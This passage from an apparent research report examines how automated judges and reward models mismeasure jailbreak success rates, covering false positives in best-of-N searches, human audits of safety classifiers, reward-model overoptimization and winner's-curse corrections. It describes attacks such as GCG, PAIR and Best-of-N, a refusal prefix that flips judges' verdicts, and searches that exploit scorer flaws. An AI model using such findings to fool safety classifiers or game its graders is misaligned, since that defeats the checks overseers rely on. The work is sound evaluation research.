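Testing on a new target doesn't remove the judge's errors, though. Zhang and colleagues name a single automated judge for these attacks, so the judge that graded the winners had probably also helped to select them. If it misreads a certain style of response, the ranking favours prompts that produce that style, and the judge then makes the same mistake when it grades the new targets' responses. For this part of the error, r is close to 1. Comparing the winners with random prompts doesn't cancel this error, because the random prompts haven't been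 through that selection.

No published study appears to have selected prompts with a predictive scorer or on development models, sent the winners again, and had people judge the new responses. Hughes and colleagues did resend winning prompts in 2024, but they had selected them for succeeding on the target itself. Such a study could be small. If people read one new response to each of 100 winning prompts, the average replay rate would have a margin of error of about 10 points, small enough to detect an overstatement of 14 points.

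## A human audit of outputs that a judge had passed

A judge that answers only yes or no has no score to inflate, but a long search will still find its mistakes. Suppose that none of N responses is harmful and that the judge wrongly passes each one as a success with probability f. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

At a false positive rate of 0.5%, 39% of failed 100-attempt searches and 99% of failed 1,000-attempt searches contain a false success.

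| False positive rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A red-teamer could check the 0.5% judge on a few hundred single responses, find almost nothing wrong with it, and then report an ASR@1000 close to 100% for a target that nobody has broken. Nguyen and colleagues, who give the same formula, therefore want researchers to check a judge under the selection procedure they will use it with.

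In practice, judges' mistakes tend to cluster on certain requests. Biroli used two judges to score the same four million responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 10,000 for each of 400 requests. Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier from IBM, passed at least one response as harmful for every request. The classifier published with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, passed none for five requests, and 39 requests had no response that both judges passed. On the 20 hardest requests, Granite Guardian passed about 1.4% of responses that the other judge rejected. Biroli labelled 97 of these by hand and found two harmful. At a false-success rate of about 1.4%, a hundred attempts on a hard request have about a 75% chance of producing at least one false success.

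### From the observed rate to the true rate

For single attempts, the observed success rate depends on the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, with both error rates estimated from human-labelled responses. TPR must exceed FPR, meaning the judge must do better than guessing, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the result becomes unstable when the two rates are close.

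Low success rates are hard to recover even with a good judge. In the earlier example, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% turned a true rate of 2% into an observed 6.7%. If its FPR is really 4%, the same observed rate implies a true rate of 3.1%, and if it is 6%, the implied true rate is 0.8%.

A red-teamer also can't apply error rates for single responses directly to ASR@N. After 100 attempts, the judge with a 0.5% false-positive rate wrongly marks 39% of unbroken requests as broken. Suppose every broken request has exactly one real success and the judge catches 90% of these successes. It then marks about 94% of broken requests as broken, including those it counts only because of a false positive among the other 99 responses. Under these assumptions, an observed ASR@100 of 60% corresponds to a true figure of about 38%. After 1,000 attempts, the judge marks over 99% of requests as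 broken whether they are or not, so the observed figure contains almost no information.

A judge's error rates also vary between sets of responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared a group of automated judges with 859 human labels. The group flagged 37.9% of harmless responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of harmful ones. In the benchmark itself, it flagged 18.65% of the responses to attacks as unsafe, which the formula converts into an impossible true rate of −42%. With the error rates from the labelled set, the group would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses, so its false positive rate must have been much lower in the benchmark.

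The mix of responses probably explains this. Most judges recognise a plain refusal, so their false positive rate is lower on a set with many refusals than on a set of borderline responses. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested judges on 200 jailbreak attempts and 100 harmless examples chosen to resemble harmful ones. The HarmBench classifier had a false positive rate of 26.8% on the full set, largely because of those 100 examples.

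### How the people chose what to label

In March 2026, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues published an audit with 6,642 human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They took 100 requests at random from HarmBench and used them to attack four open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters: two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. The five attacks were plain requests sent repeatedly, GCG, PAIR, a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to improve the prompt, and Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request.

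Most of those attempts end in a refusal, and labelling them all would have used up the budget. The researchers therefore first screened the responses with a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, a judge that scores responses from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. The researchers did 2,370 of the labels themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a response counted as harmful if it was labelled 3 (partial compliance) or higher.

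People found 1,437 of the responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of what StrongREJECT had passed was harmful. One sentence in the paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful. That can't be right, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls from each level to the next. If 78% were harmful, levels 1 and 2 would hold only 1,437 responses between them, so each of the three higher levels could hold at most 718, too few to total 5,205.

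The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful, so a coin flip would score 50%. The judges averaged 57% according to the paper's text, but 53% according to a caption. The HarmBench classifier scored 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% on the larger Gemma's.

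A badly chosen threshold doesn't explain these results. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Near-chance accuracy on a filtered sample

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial safety evaluations. This conclusion is too broad because they tested the judges only on responses that another judge had already passed, and that screening removed nearly all the easy cases.

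In a hypothetical set of 10,000 responses, 200 are harmful. One judge passes 180 of the harmful responses and 640 harmless ones, so 22% of what it passes is harmful. A second judge rejects the 9,160 harmless responses that the first also rejected, and guesses at random on the remaining 840. It would score 50% on a balanced sample of the responses that the first judge passed, but about 96% on the full set. Even 96% isn't very reassuring, since a judge that rejected everything would score 98%, and the second judge would count about 420 successes when there are only 200.

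Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on responses that no judge had screened in this way. On 400 labelled responses that included refusals, StrongREJECT was 89.5% accurate and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. The best judge, JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and grades each one, reached 92.3%. On 330 responses from GPT-4o mini with the refusals removed, 22% of which were harmful, StrongREJECT scored 93.0% and JADES 95.2%. Mu ran StrongREJECT's written rubric on a 27-billion-parameter model, so this was not quite the judge that Schwinn and colleagues used. JADES also comes from the same work as one of the two datasets. Even so, judges are far better than chance on ordinary jailbreak responses.

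Judges such as JADES may still be too unreliable for a long search. JADES wrongly passed 3.9% of the responses that were harmless but not refusals. If a search produces a hundred such responses to one request and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that it will wrongly pass at least one.

The balanced sample is a good test of how much a second judge adds once the first has passed a response. A judge that scores 50% on it adds nothing, because its TPR equals its FPR, which makes the correction's denominator zero. Such a judge can't help remove false positives from StrongREJECT's successes.

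Mistakes by the labellers are unlikely to explain the result. When the researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions. If 5% of all labels were wrong, about a fifth of the "harmful" labels would be mistakes, because harmless responses were much more common. Even with those mistakes, a perfect judge would have scored around 90% on the balanced sample.

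Labellers rated whether the target complied, regardless of whether its answer was accurate. Malicious code that would never run still counted as harmful if the target had evidently tried to write it. If the standard had required working instructions, the harmful share would probably have been below 22%. StrongREJECT scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, so some of its disagreements with people may come from a different definition of success.

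### Best-of-N after correction for precision

Schwinn and colleagues also estimated how judge errors affect published success rates by multiplying each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of judged successes that were real. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. This is the expected direction, because false positives accumulate over thousands of attempts.

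For single attempts, the arithmetic is simple:

observed rate × precision = TPR × true rate,

because both sides equal the share of all responses that are harmful and that the judge passed. The correction is convenient because people need to label only the passed responses. It removes the false positives but leaves out any real successes that the judge missed.

Multiplying ASR@N by the judge's precision can lower it far too much. Suppose that every request in a test has ten passed responses and that 22% of passed responses are harmful. The correction reduces an ASR of 100% to 22%, which is right if all the harmful responses belong to 22% of the requests. But if they are spread evenly and independently, about 92% of requests have at least one, and an attacker who reads all ten responses will find it. Best-of-N's last place therefore applies when somebody takes one typical passed response per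 request, and doesn't show that Best-of-N breaks the fewest requests.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several passed responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. This helps only if some of those responses are real successes. On Biroli's hardest requests, where about 2% of the labelled responses were harmful, ten passed responses would include at least one real success only about 19% of the time.

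The paper also offers a smaller test set, ReliableBench, made up of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, with an average accuracy of 70%. Some of the improvement over the full set is probably due to another winner's curse, since the same labels were used to choose the requests and to measure accuracy.

### Changing the judge and keeping the responses

Two other studies from 2026 compared judges on fixed sets of responses but used few or no independent human labels. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, an open-source program that runs many types of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. Most of its built-in judges look for certain words or patterns. They collected about 23,000 responses from three targets and judged them again with Grok 4.1. Grok's verdicts differed from Garak's on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25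 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six categories.

The researchers used GPT-5.2 as a reference to find out which judge was right. Measured against it, Garak's built-in judges were 72% accurate in the 22 unstable categories and Grok 4.1 was 89% accurate, though the built-in judges did better in four categories. One of the researchers also labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had wrongly counted the response as a success. The comparison may also favor Grok 4.1 because language models often make the same mistakes, but this probably doesn't explain the whole 17-point gap.

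Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges across eight attacks, three targets and 50 requests. One attack translated requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% under a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% under a trained classifier, and 2.7% under Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first under the phrase search and last under Qwen3. A set of persuasive prompts had a higher success rate under Qwen3 (52.7%) than under the classifier (6.7%), but Qwen3 had written those prompts, so it wasn't an independent judge of them. The rankings depend heavily on the judge, and without human labels for every response, we can't tell which ranking is correct.

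### Panels of judges

Schwinn and colleagues found no clear relation between the average score of their four judges and the human ratings, which suggests that using several judges may not solve the problem. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. The researchers also tested individual judges on responses that all the other judges got wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, another's from 59% to 30%, and a third's from 51% to 23%.

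This evidence is less general than it looks, because StrongREJECT had already removed the responses on which judges would have agreed easily and correctly. Erez and colleagues didn't use that filter and also found no benefit from combining judges. A majority vote of Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 was 88.1% accurate, while Grok 4.1 alone was 89.3% accurate. That difference is too small to mean much when the reference is wrong about 7% of the time, but the panel evidently didn't help.

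Shared errors are the likely reason. Kohli's nine judges provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges comparing pairs of responses were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Even a unanimous vote of the ten provided no more evidence than that. Neither study was about jailbreaks.

A panel can still help a red-teamer who mainly wants to avoid false successes. In Biroli's audit, 14% of the responses that Granite Guardian passed were harmful, compared with 79% of those that the HarmBench classifier passed and 88% of those that both judges passed. However, the HarmBench classifier passed only 30% of the harmful responses that at least one judge had passed, and requiring both judges to agree can't increase that share.

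### Real successes that judges miss

An audit of only the responses that a judge passed can't find the harmful ones it rejected. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 responses, including both passed and rejected ones. Three people labelled each response, and about 45% were harmful. The success rates in the table are calculated from Gao's figures for precision and true positive rate (TPR).

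| Judge | Precision | TPR | Observed success rate | Observed rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

Multiplying by precision brings the HarmBench classifier's estimate close to the true value, but it moves the estimates from the three general-purpose models further away. To correct for misses as well, a red-teamer has to divide by TPR, which requires labels for responses the judge rejected. Gao tested small models with an untuned prompt, so other language-model judges may do much better. The responses also came from the HarmBench classifier's own validation set, so it could be expected to do well on them.

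Judges miss some harmful responses because of how the responses begin. Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses that the judges had correctly passed, and left the rest unchanged. The three general-purpose models then reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%. A target that apologises and then complies could therefore look much safer than it is.

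Other audits that included rejected responses found that the judge's errors were mostly false positives. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge passed 54.9% of responses and people considered 29.7% harmful. False positives made up 25.9% of all responses and misses only 0.7%, so correcting for precision would have brought the judge's rate close to the human one. For *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, people checked equal numbers of judged successes and failures against records of the agents' actions and found mistakes only among the successes.

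The judge used by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, errs in the other direction. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a field such as chemistry or biology. On 600 labelled responses, their judge wrongly passed 2.3% of failures but missed 23.6% of real successes, and 33% in biology. If these rates held for every jailbreak, one would need a true success rate of about 98% for the judge to record 75%. In biology, the judge would record an average of only 67% for a jailbreak that always worked. Yet ten expert-designed jailbreaks reached the threshold in biology against Grok 4.3, so the miss rate must vary between attacks.

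It also depends on how Timm and colleagues chose their sample. For the two more vulnerable targets, they labelled equal numbers of passed and rejected responses. Their percentages are consistent with 58 misses, which would mean nearly 30% of those rejected responses were actually successes. If that share stays the same for a strong jailbreak, an observed success rate of 75% corresponds to a true rate of about 79%. The leaderboard probably undercounts universal jailbreaks in either case, but by very different amounts.

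Even a low rate of misses among rejected responses can matter, because a long search produces so many rejections. Biroli labelled 96 responses that both judges had rejected and found three harmful ones. At that rate, the 3.8 million such responses would include about 119,000 missed successes, four times as many as the two judges had found between them. The true success rate would then be about 3.7%, close to Granite Guardian's 4.4%, even though most of the responses it passed were harmless. This estimate rests on only three harmful labels, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 9%. Correcting Granite Guardian's figure for precision alone would have given 0.6%.

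## When a larger N makes a reward model select worse outputs

A reward model is a language model that developers train to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Given a prompt and a response, it returns a single number. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots and to pick the best of N responses to a prompt. Picking the best of N responses resembles a best-of-N attack search but is much easier to study, because researchers can often check the picks against a known answer. This makes it a good test case for any scorer trained on examples.

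In the earlier model with equal, independent normal noise, a larger N increases the overstatement but also yields a better prompt. With a learned scorer, a larger N can yield a worse one.

In the simple model, the winner improves as N grows because a larger N raises the winning score, and a higher score always predicts a higher true value. The same is true of any pool of prompts if the score is the number of successes in a fixed number of correctly judged trials. A prompt that succeeded in 9 of 16 trials has at least as high an expected replay rate as one that succeeded in 8. This isn't guaranteed for a learned scorer, because its highest scores may go to outputs it overrates.

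### The rise and the fall

The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation. Because human labels were expensive, the researchers replaced them with the preferences of a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those preferences. They then used a small model to pick the best of n responses and recorded the large model's score for the pick.

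As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The large model's score followed

score = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

The quantity d measures how far selection moves the outputs away from what the chatbot usually writes, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. Because d grows slowly with n, this only extended the range of d from 2.4 to 3.2. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the outputs selected with them got worse more slowly.

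Gao and colleagues also derived the shrinkage formula for independent normal noise and pointed out that such noise can't cause quality to fall as N grows. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs that are unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping.

Output quality can also start to fall at a small N. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled only 32 responses per prompt. On a set of programming problems, many reward models were already selecting worse responses than they had from fewer samples.

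### Right and wrong outputs compete for the top score

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains why a larger N can lead to worse selections by comparing two score distributions, one for correct outputs and one for incorrect outputs. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct output outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. At large N, this depends only on the upper tails of the two distributions.

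Suppose both are normal. Correct outputs have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect outputs have μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations, so the two maxima are level when

μ_c + σ_c √(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 log n).

Solving for n gives the turning point

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

A larger n can make a reward model select worse outputs when correct outputs have the higher mean score but incorrect outputs have the larger spread. The gap in means helps correct outputs by the same amount at every n, while the larger spread helps incorrect outputs more as n grows. With a mean gap of 1 and spreads of 0.8 and 1.2, the two effects balance at n* = exp(1/0.32), or about 23.

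The next table uses the same figures and gives the chance that the highest-scoring output is correct, calculated from the full distributions.

| N | If half of all outputs are correct | If 2% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 10 | 70% | 5% |
| 100 | 58% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 0.3% |

The last column is closer to a jailbreak search. With 100 candidates, there is an 87% chance that at least one is correct, but the scorer picks a correct one only 3% of the time.

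n* only approximates the best N. Yano and colleagues describe it as a rough crossover point, and its formula ignores the share of outputs that are correct. When half of the outputs are correct, accuracy peaks at around seven candidates and has fallen to 67% at n* = 23. The formula is also extremely sensitive to its inputs. Doubling the mean gap raises n* from 23 to about 270,000.

In this example, a score of 1.8 is the strongest evidence that an output is correct, because it is 2.8 times as common among correct outputs as among incorrect ones. That ratio falls to 1.5 at a score of 3 and to about a third at 4. Above 1.8, a higher score means the output is less likely to be correct, and a large N makes such scores almost certain.

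With other combinations of means and spreads, accuracy can rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall at first and then recover as N grows. Even when it rises towards 100%, it does so slowly. An imperfect scorer's failure rate in the normal model shrinks roughly as a power of N, while a perfect selector's shrinks exponentially with N.

### What happened with real reward models

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 stored responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of pairs. In 71% of pairs, correct answers had the higher average but incorrect answers had the larger variance, a combination that should eventually make accuracy fall as N grows.

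Overall accuracy still rose. With one of the six reward models, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 candidates to 39.5% at 8,192. Accuracy fell only in the cases that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking, from 15.7% to 4.9%.

One likely reason is that the turning point is often at an N too large to sample in practice. Going by the paper's summary figures, n* for this reward model is about 125 for Llama 3 8B's answers to grade-school mathematics problems and about 25,000 for its answers to harder ones. For the much weaker Pythia 12B on the harder problems, n* has more than 300 digits. Variance can also be misleading, because many of the score distributions have a longer tail on the low side, so some of the extra spread among incorrect answers comes from answers that score too low to be selected.

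The collapse in the hacking cases may be partly an artefact of how they were chosen. A sample of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 will usually contain the pool's top-scoring response, so accuracy at that size depends heavily on whether that one response is correct. If Yano and colleagues chose the hacking cases because accuracy fell in them, they will have included some where the top response just happened to be incorrect.

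### When a very high score means almost nothing

A scorer's errors have a heavy tail if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Very large errors are then rare, but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose that errors are independent of true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true values do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, as the score required for selection rises without limit, the average true value of the selected outputs approaches the average for all outputs.

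For example, suppose that true values follow a standard normal distribution and errors follow a heavy-tailed one, the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expected true value is then about 1.0 for a score of 3, 0.4 for a score of 10, and 0.2 for a score of 20. With normal errors of the same variance, it would be 0.75, 2.5 and 5. When errors follow the t distribution, a score of 20 almost certainly comes from a huge error, so it gives hardly any information about the output.

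Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are independent and their tails are light enough, a stricter cut-off keeps raising the average true value of the outputs that pass, and this average grows without limit if true values have no upper limit.

Light-tailed errors can still make a scorer favour worse outputs if the errors depend on an output's true value. In one counterexample, the scorer makes errors only on outputs of middling value and is exactly right about the rest. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, but the highest scores still go to middling outputs. A jailbreak scorer could easily behave like this if it is accurate on plain refusals and full compliance but unreliable on vague responses.

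Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails when they tested two open reward models on sampled text. The scores from one model, Starling 7B, looked roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of true values. They think dependence between the two explains the fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

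They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case in training. It wouldn't help a best-of-N search, because squeezing the scores into a range from 0 to 1 leaves them in the same order, and the search still selects the same output.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

More training data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the best N for each, up to 8,192. The improvement at the best N grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under their theoretical upper limit, 500 times as much data allows only about 37% more improvement, even if every comparison is relevant to the prompt.

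Stopping early takes less compute. Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the scores as they come in, assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers, and stop sampling once they pass the estimated n*. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and a budget of 8,192, this cut sampling by 28% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. In the hacking cases it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still well below the 15.7% at 32 candidates. The method seems better at reducing sampling than at preventing bad picks.

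*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem a winner's curse and proposes hedging against it. The paper proves that under best-of-N the average true value has at most one turning point as N changes, so someone who knows the true values of a sample of outputs can hedge by searching for the best N. Another form of hedging picks one of the N candidates at random, favouring those with higher scores, and uses the same sample to decide how strongly to favour them.

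Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set each response's true value equal to its score, except in the top 5% of scores, where a higher score meant a lower true value. With 50 candidates, the highest-scoring one has a 92% chance of coming from that top 5%. From about 50 candidates on, the hedged choice had a true value about 10% higher than the plain best-of-N choice. In a second test, with trained reward models, hedging kept the true value near its peak while it declined under plain best-of-N. When a reward model was wrong throughout, hedging worked best when set to disregard the model's scores entirely.

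Hedging improves the choice of output but doesn't correct the number reported for it. Hedging also requires correct judgements of high-scoring outputs, which a red-teamer could use to correct the reported rate directly.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid needing labels by penalising unfamiliar outputs. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts badly when a response is unusual, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score. They tested this on answers from Llama 3.2 3B. Each cell in the table gives accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

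| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty clearly helped, even though Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, the best results came from ignoring the reward model. Some of the gain may come from formatting, since the penalty favours responses in the usual format. In the paper's main example of a bad pick, the answer was wrong and also lacked the required format.

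### Errors that an attacker searches for

All of these results concern outputs sampled at random from a model. A rare flaw in the scorer is then fairly harmless, because random sampling is unlikely to trigger it. If one prompt in a million triggers the flaw, a search of 1,000 random prompts has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Many attack methods instead rewrite a prompt repeatedly and keep whichever version scores best. Suppose the flaw requires six features, each of which appears in one prompt in ten and raises the score a little. A random prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of having all six. But because each feature raises the score, a search that tries ten rewrites per round and keeps the best one gains a new feature in about 65% of rounds. It therefore needs only about nine rounds, or roughly 90 scored prompts, to find the flaw.

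This makes N a poor measure of how much a search has optimized against its scorer, and a correction that a red-teamer estimates from random prompts may be far too small. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves don't cover deliberate manipulation of the scorer, because their models weren't capable of it.

Kwa and colleagues searched for inputs that would exploit Starling 7B, using an automated method that adjusts text to raise its score. The highest-scoring input reached 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but the chat model would practically never have written it. This is mildly reassuring about one reward model. However, a stronger search might have found a worse exploit, and an attacker isn't limited to text that a chatbot would plausibly write.

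### From answers to attack prompts

Most of this evidence concerns answers to mathematics, programming and general questions. It applies to attack prompts only if the selection depends on a learned scorer rather than on a count of correctly judged successes.

The scorer's errors must also be worst near the top of its range. In Yano and colleagues' terms, the scores of failed attacks would need a heavier upper tail than those of successful ones. This is plausible, because failures range from plain refusals to responses that look harmful but aren't. In Schwinn and colleagues' audit, only 22% of the responses that a judge had passed were harmful, so high scores can be mostly wrong. The audit doesn't establish whether the share of real successes falls further as scores rise.

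Attack prompts also differ from answers because their true value is a replay rate, so they don't divide neatly into correct and incorrect. It therefore matters whether the expected replay rate keeps rising across the whole range of scores. A red-teamer could test this by resending some prompts from the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% of scores and having people judge the responses. If the replay rate is lower in the top 0.1% than in the top 1%, a smaller search would have found better prompts.

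The remedies may not carry over to red-teaming as easily. Yu and colleagues expect their penalty to work on safety tasks, but they tested it only on reasoning. A well-defended target refuses nearly every harmful request, so a response that complies is unusual. A penalty on unfamiliar responses could therefore discard real successes along with responses the scorer overrated.

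## Near-duplicate candidates and reused test items in prompt search

The formulas for the overstatement treat the N candidates as separate draws with unrelated errors, which is seldom true of real prompt pools. One language model usually writes all the candidates from the same instructions, so many of them are rewordings of a few ideas. An evolutionary search adds to the repetition by building new prompts from earlier winners. The red-teamer also tests every candidate on the same requests and scores the responses with the same scoring model. If the requests are easy or the scorer is lenient, every score in the pool will be too high.

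### Errors that the whole pool shares

Suppose that prompt i, with replay rate θ_i, gets the score

X_i = θ_i + c + ε_i,

where c is an error common to the whole pool and ε_i is the prompt's own error. The private errors have variance v, and the two kinds of error together have variance s². As with the shared survey error in the oil auctions, c doesn't affect which score is highest, so only the private errors can mislead the selection. The earlier derivation then goes through with v in place of s², and c is added at the end:

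overstatement = k_N v/√(t² + v) + c.

The table uses the earlier worked example, with 100 prompts, an average replay rate of 0.20 and t = s = 0.10.

| Share of error variance common to the pool | Overstatement from selection | Winner's average replay rate | Typical size of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.7 points | 0.38 | 0 |
| 50% | 10.2 points | 0.40 | 7.1 points |
| 90% | 2.4 points | 0.44 | 9.5 points |
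| 100% | 0 | 0.45 | 10.0 points |

When candidates share errors, the red-teamer picks a better prompt and selection inflates its score less. But the shared error c stays in the reported score. If c comes from the choice of requests, it averages zero over many tests, but when half the variance is shared, it has about a one-in-six chance of adding more than 7 points in any one test. If c comes from a lenient judge, it shifts the score in the same direction every time.

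Shrinkage also needs adjusting. Hu and Tang model self-rewriting instructions with a shared error, c, and show that the winner's lead over the pool average should be multiplied by t²/(t² + v), which is two thirds in the 50% row. Suppose the pool averages 0.27 and the winner scores 0.58. A red-teamer who knows from other evidence that such pools average 0.20 should report about 0.41. One who uses the pool's own average will report 0.48, because the pool's scores alone can't distinguish a high c from a strong set of prompts.

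A red-teamer can also easily subtract too much. The scores in the 50% row have a variance of 0.015, and subtracting the full error variance of 0.010 gives a t² of 0.005, half its real value. The corrected rate for an average winner is then 0.30, though its replay rate is 0.40. Hu and Tang made this mistake in the pilot estimates for their main study and kept the values because they had fixed them in advance.

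### The effective number of candidates

Near-duplicates, such as two rewordings of one prompt, share errors and tend to have similar replay rates, so testing both is a little like testing one prompt twice. The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same selection effect as the correlated pool.

If every pair of scores has correlation φ and all scores have the same spread, the highest score exceeds the expected average by √(1 − φ) × k_N standard deviations. The effective number is therefore the n that satisfies

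k_n = √(1 − φ) × k_N.

A hundred candidates with φ = 0.5 have a selection effect of 1.77, the same as 16 independent candidates. With φ = 0.9, a hundred candidates are equivalent to about three independent ones.

Other formulas with the same name measure different things. For a hundred candidates at φ = 0.5, the relevant count for the winner's curse is 16. The count of independent votes on a panel of judges, which describes how much an average varies, is 2. The participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions of variation a table of results contains, is 4. A red-teamer who uses either of the other counts would correct too little for the winner's curse.

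### Three tasks and about 105 prompts

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (August 2026) measured the bias on real prompt pools. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), sentences as subjective or objective (Subj), and news stories by topic (AG News). The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each of four combinations of task and model, the researchers recorded whether each prompt got each test item right. They could then repeatedly draw N prompts and m items from the stored results, pick the best prompt, and compare that prompt's score on the m items with its accuracy on other data.

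The bias grew with the number of prompts, N, and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of test items. On Subj, with 100 prompts and 100 items, the winner's score was 8.8 percentage points too high. For pools of 105 to 111 prompts, the participation ratio and a calculation from the observed selection effect both gave an effective number of independent prompts of roughly 1.5 to 3.5.

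The researchers found that prompts generated by a language model were less varied than hand-written prompts or their paraphrases, the opposite of what they had expected. The effective number was 2% to 4% of the actual number for generated prompts and 14% to 24% for the other two kinds. But this comparison favours small groups, because an effective number can't fall below one. Five identical prompts would score 20%, and a hundred identical prompts would score 1%.

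They also compared six ways of reporting the winner:

- Leave its score unchanged.
- Choose the winner on some of the items and score it on the rest.
- Cross-fit, which means letting the parts of the test set swap roles and averaging the results.
- Estimate the bias by resampling the items and repeating the selection, then subtract it.
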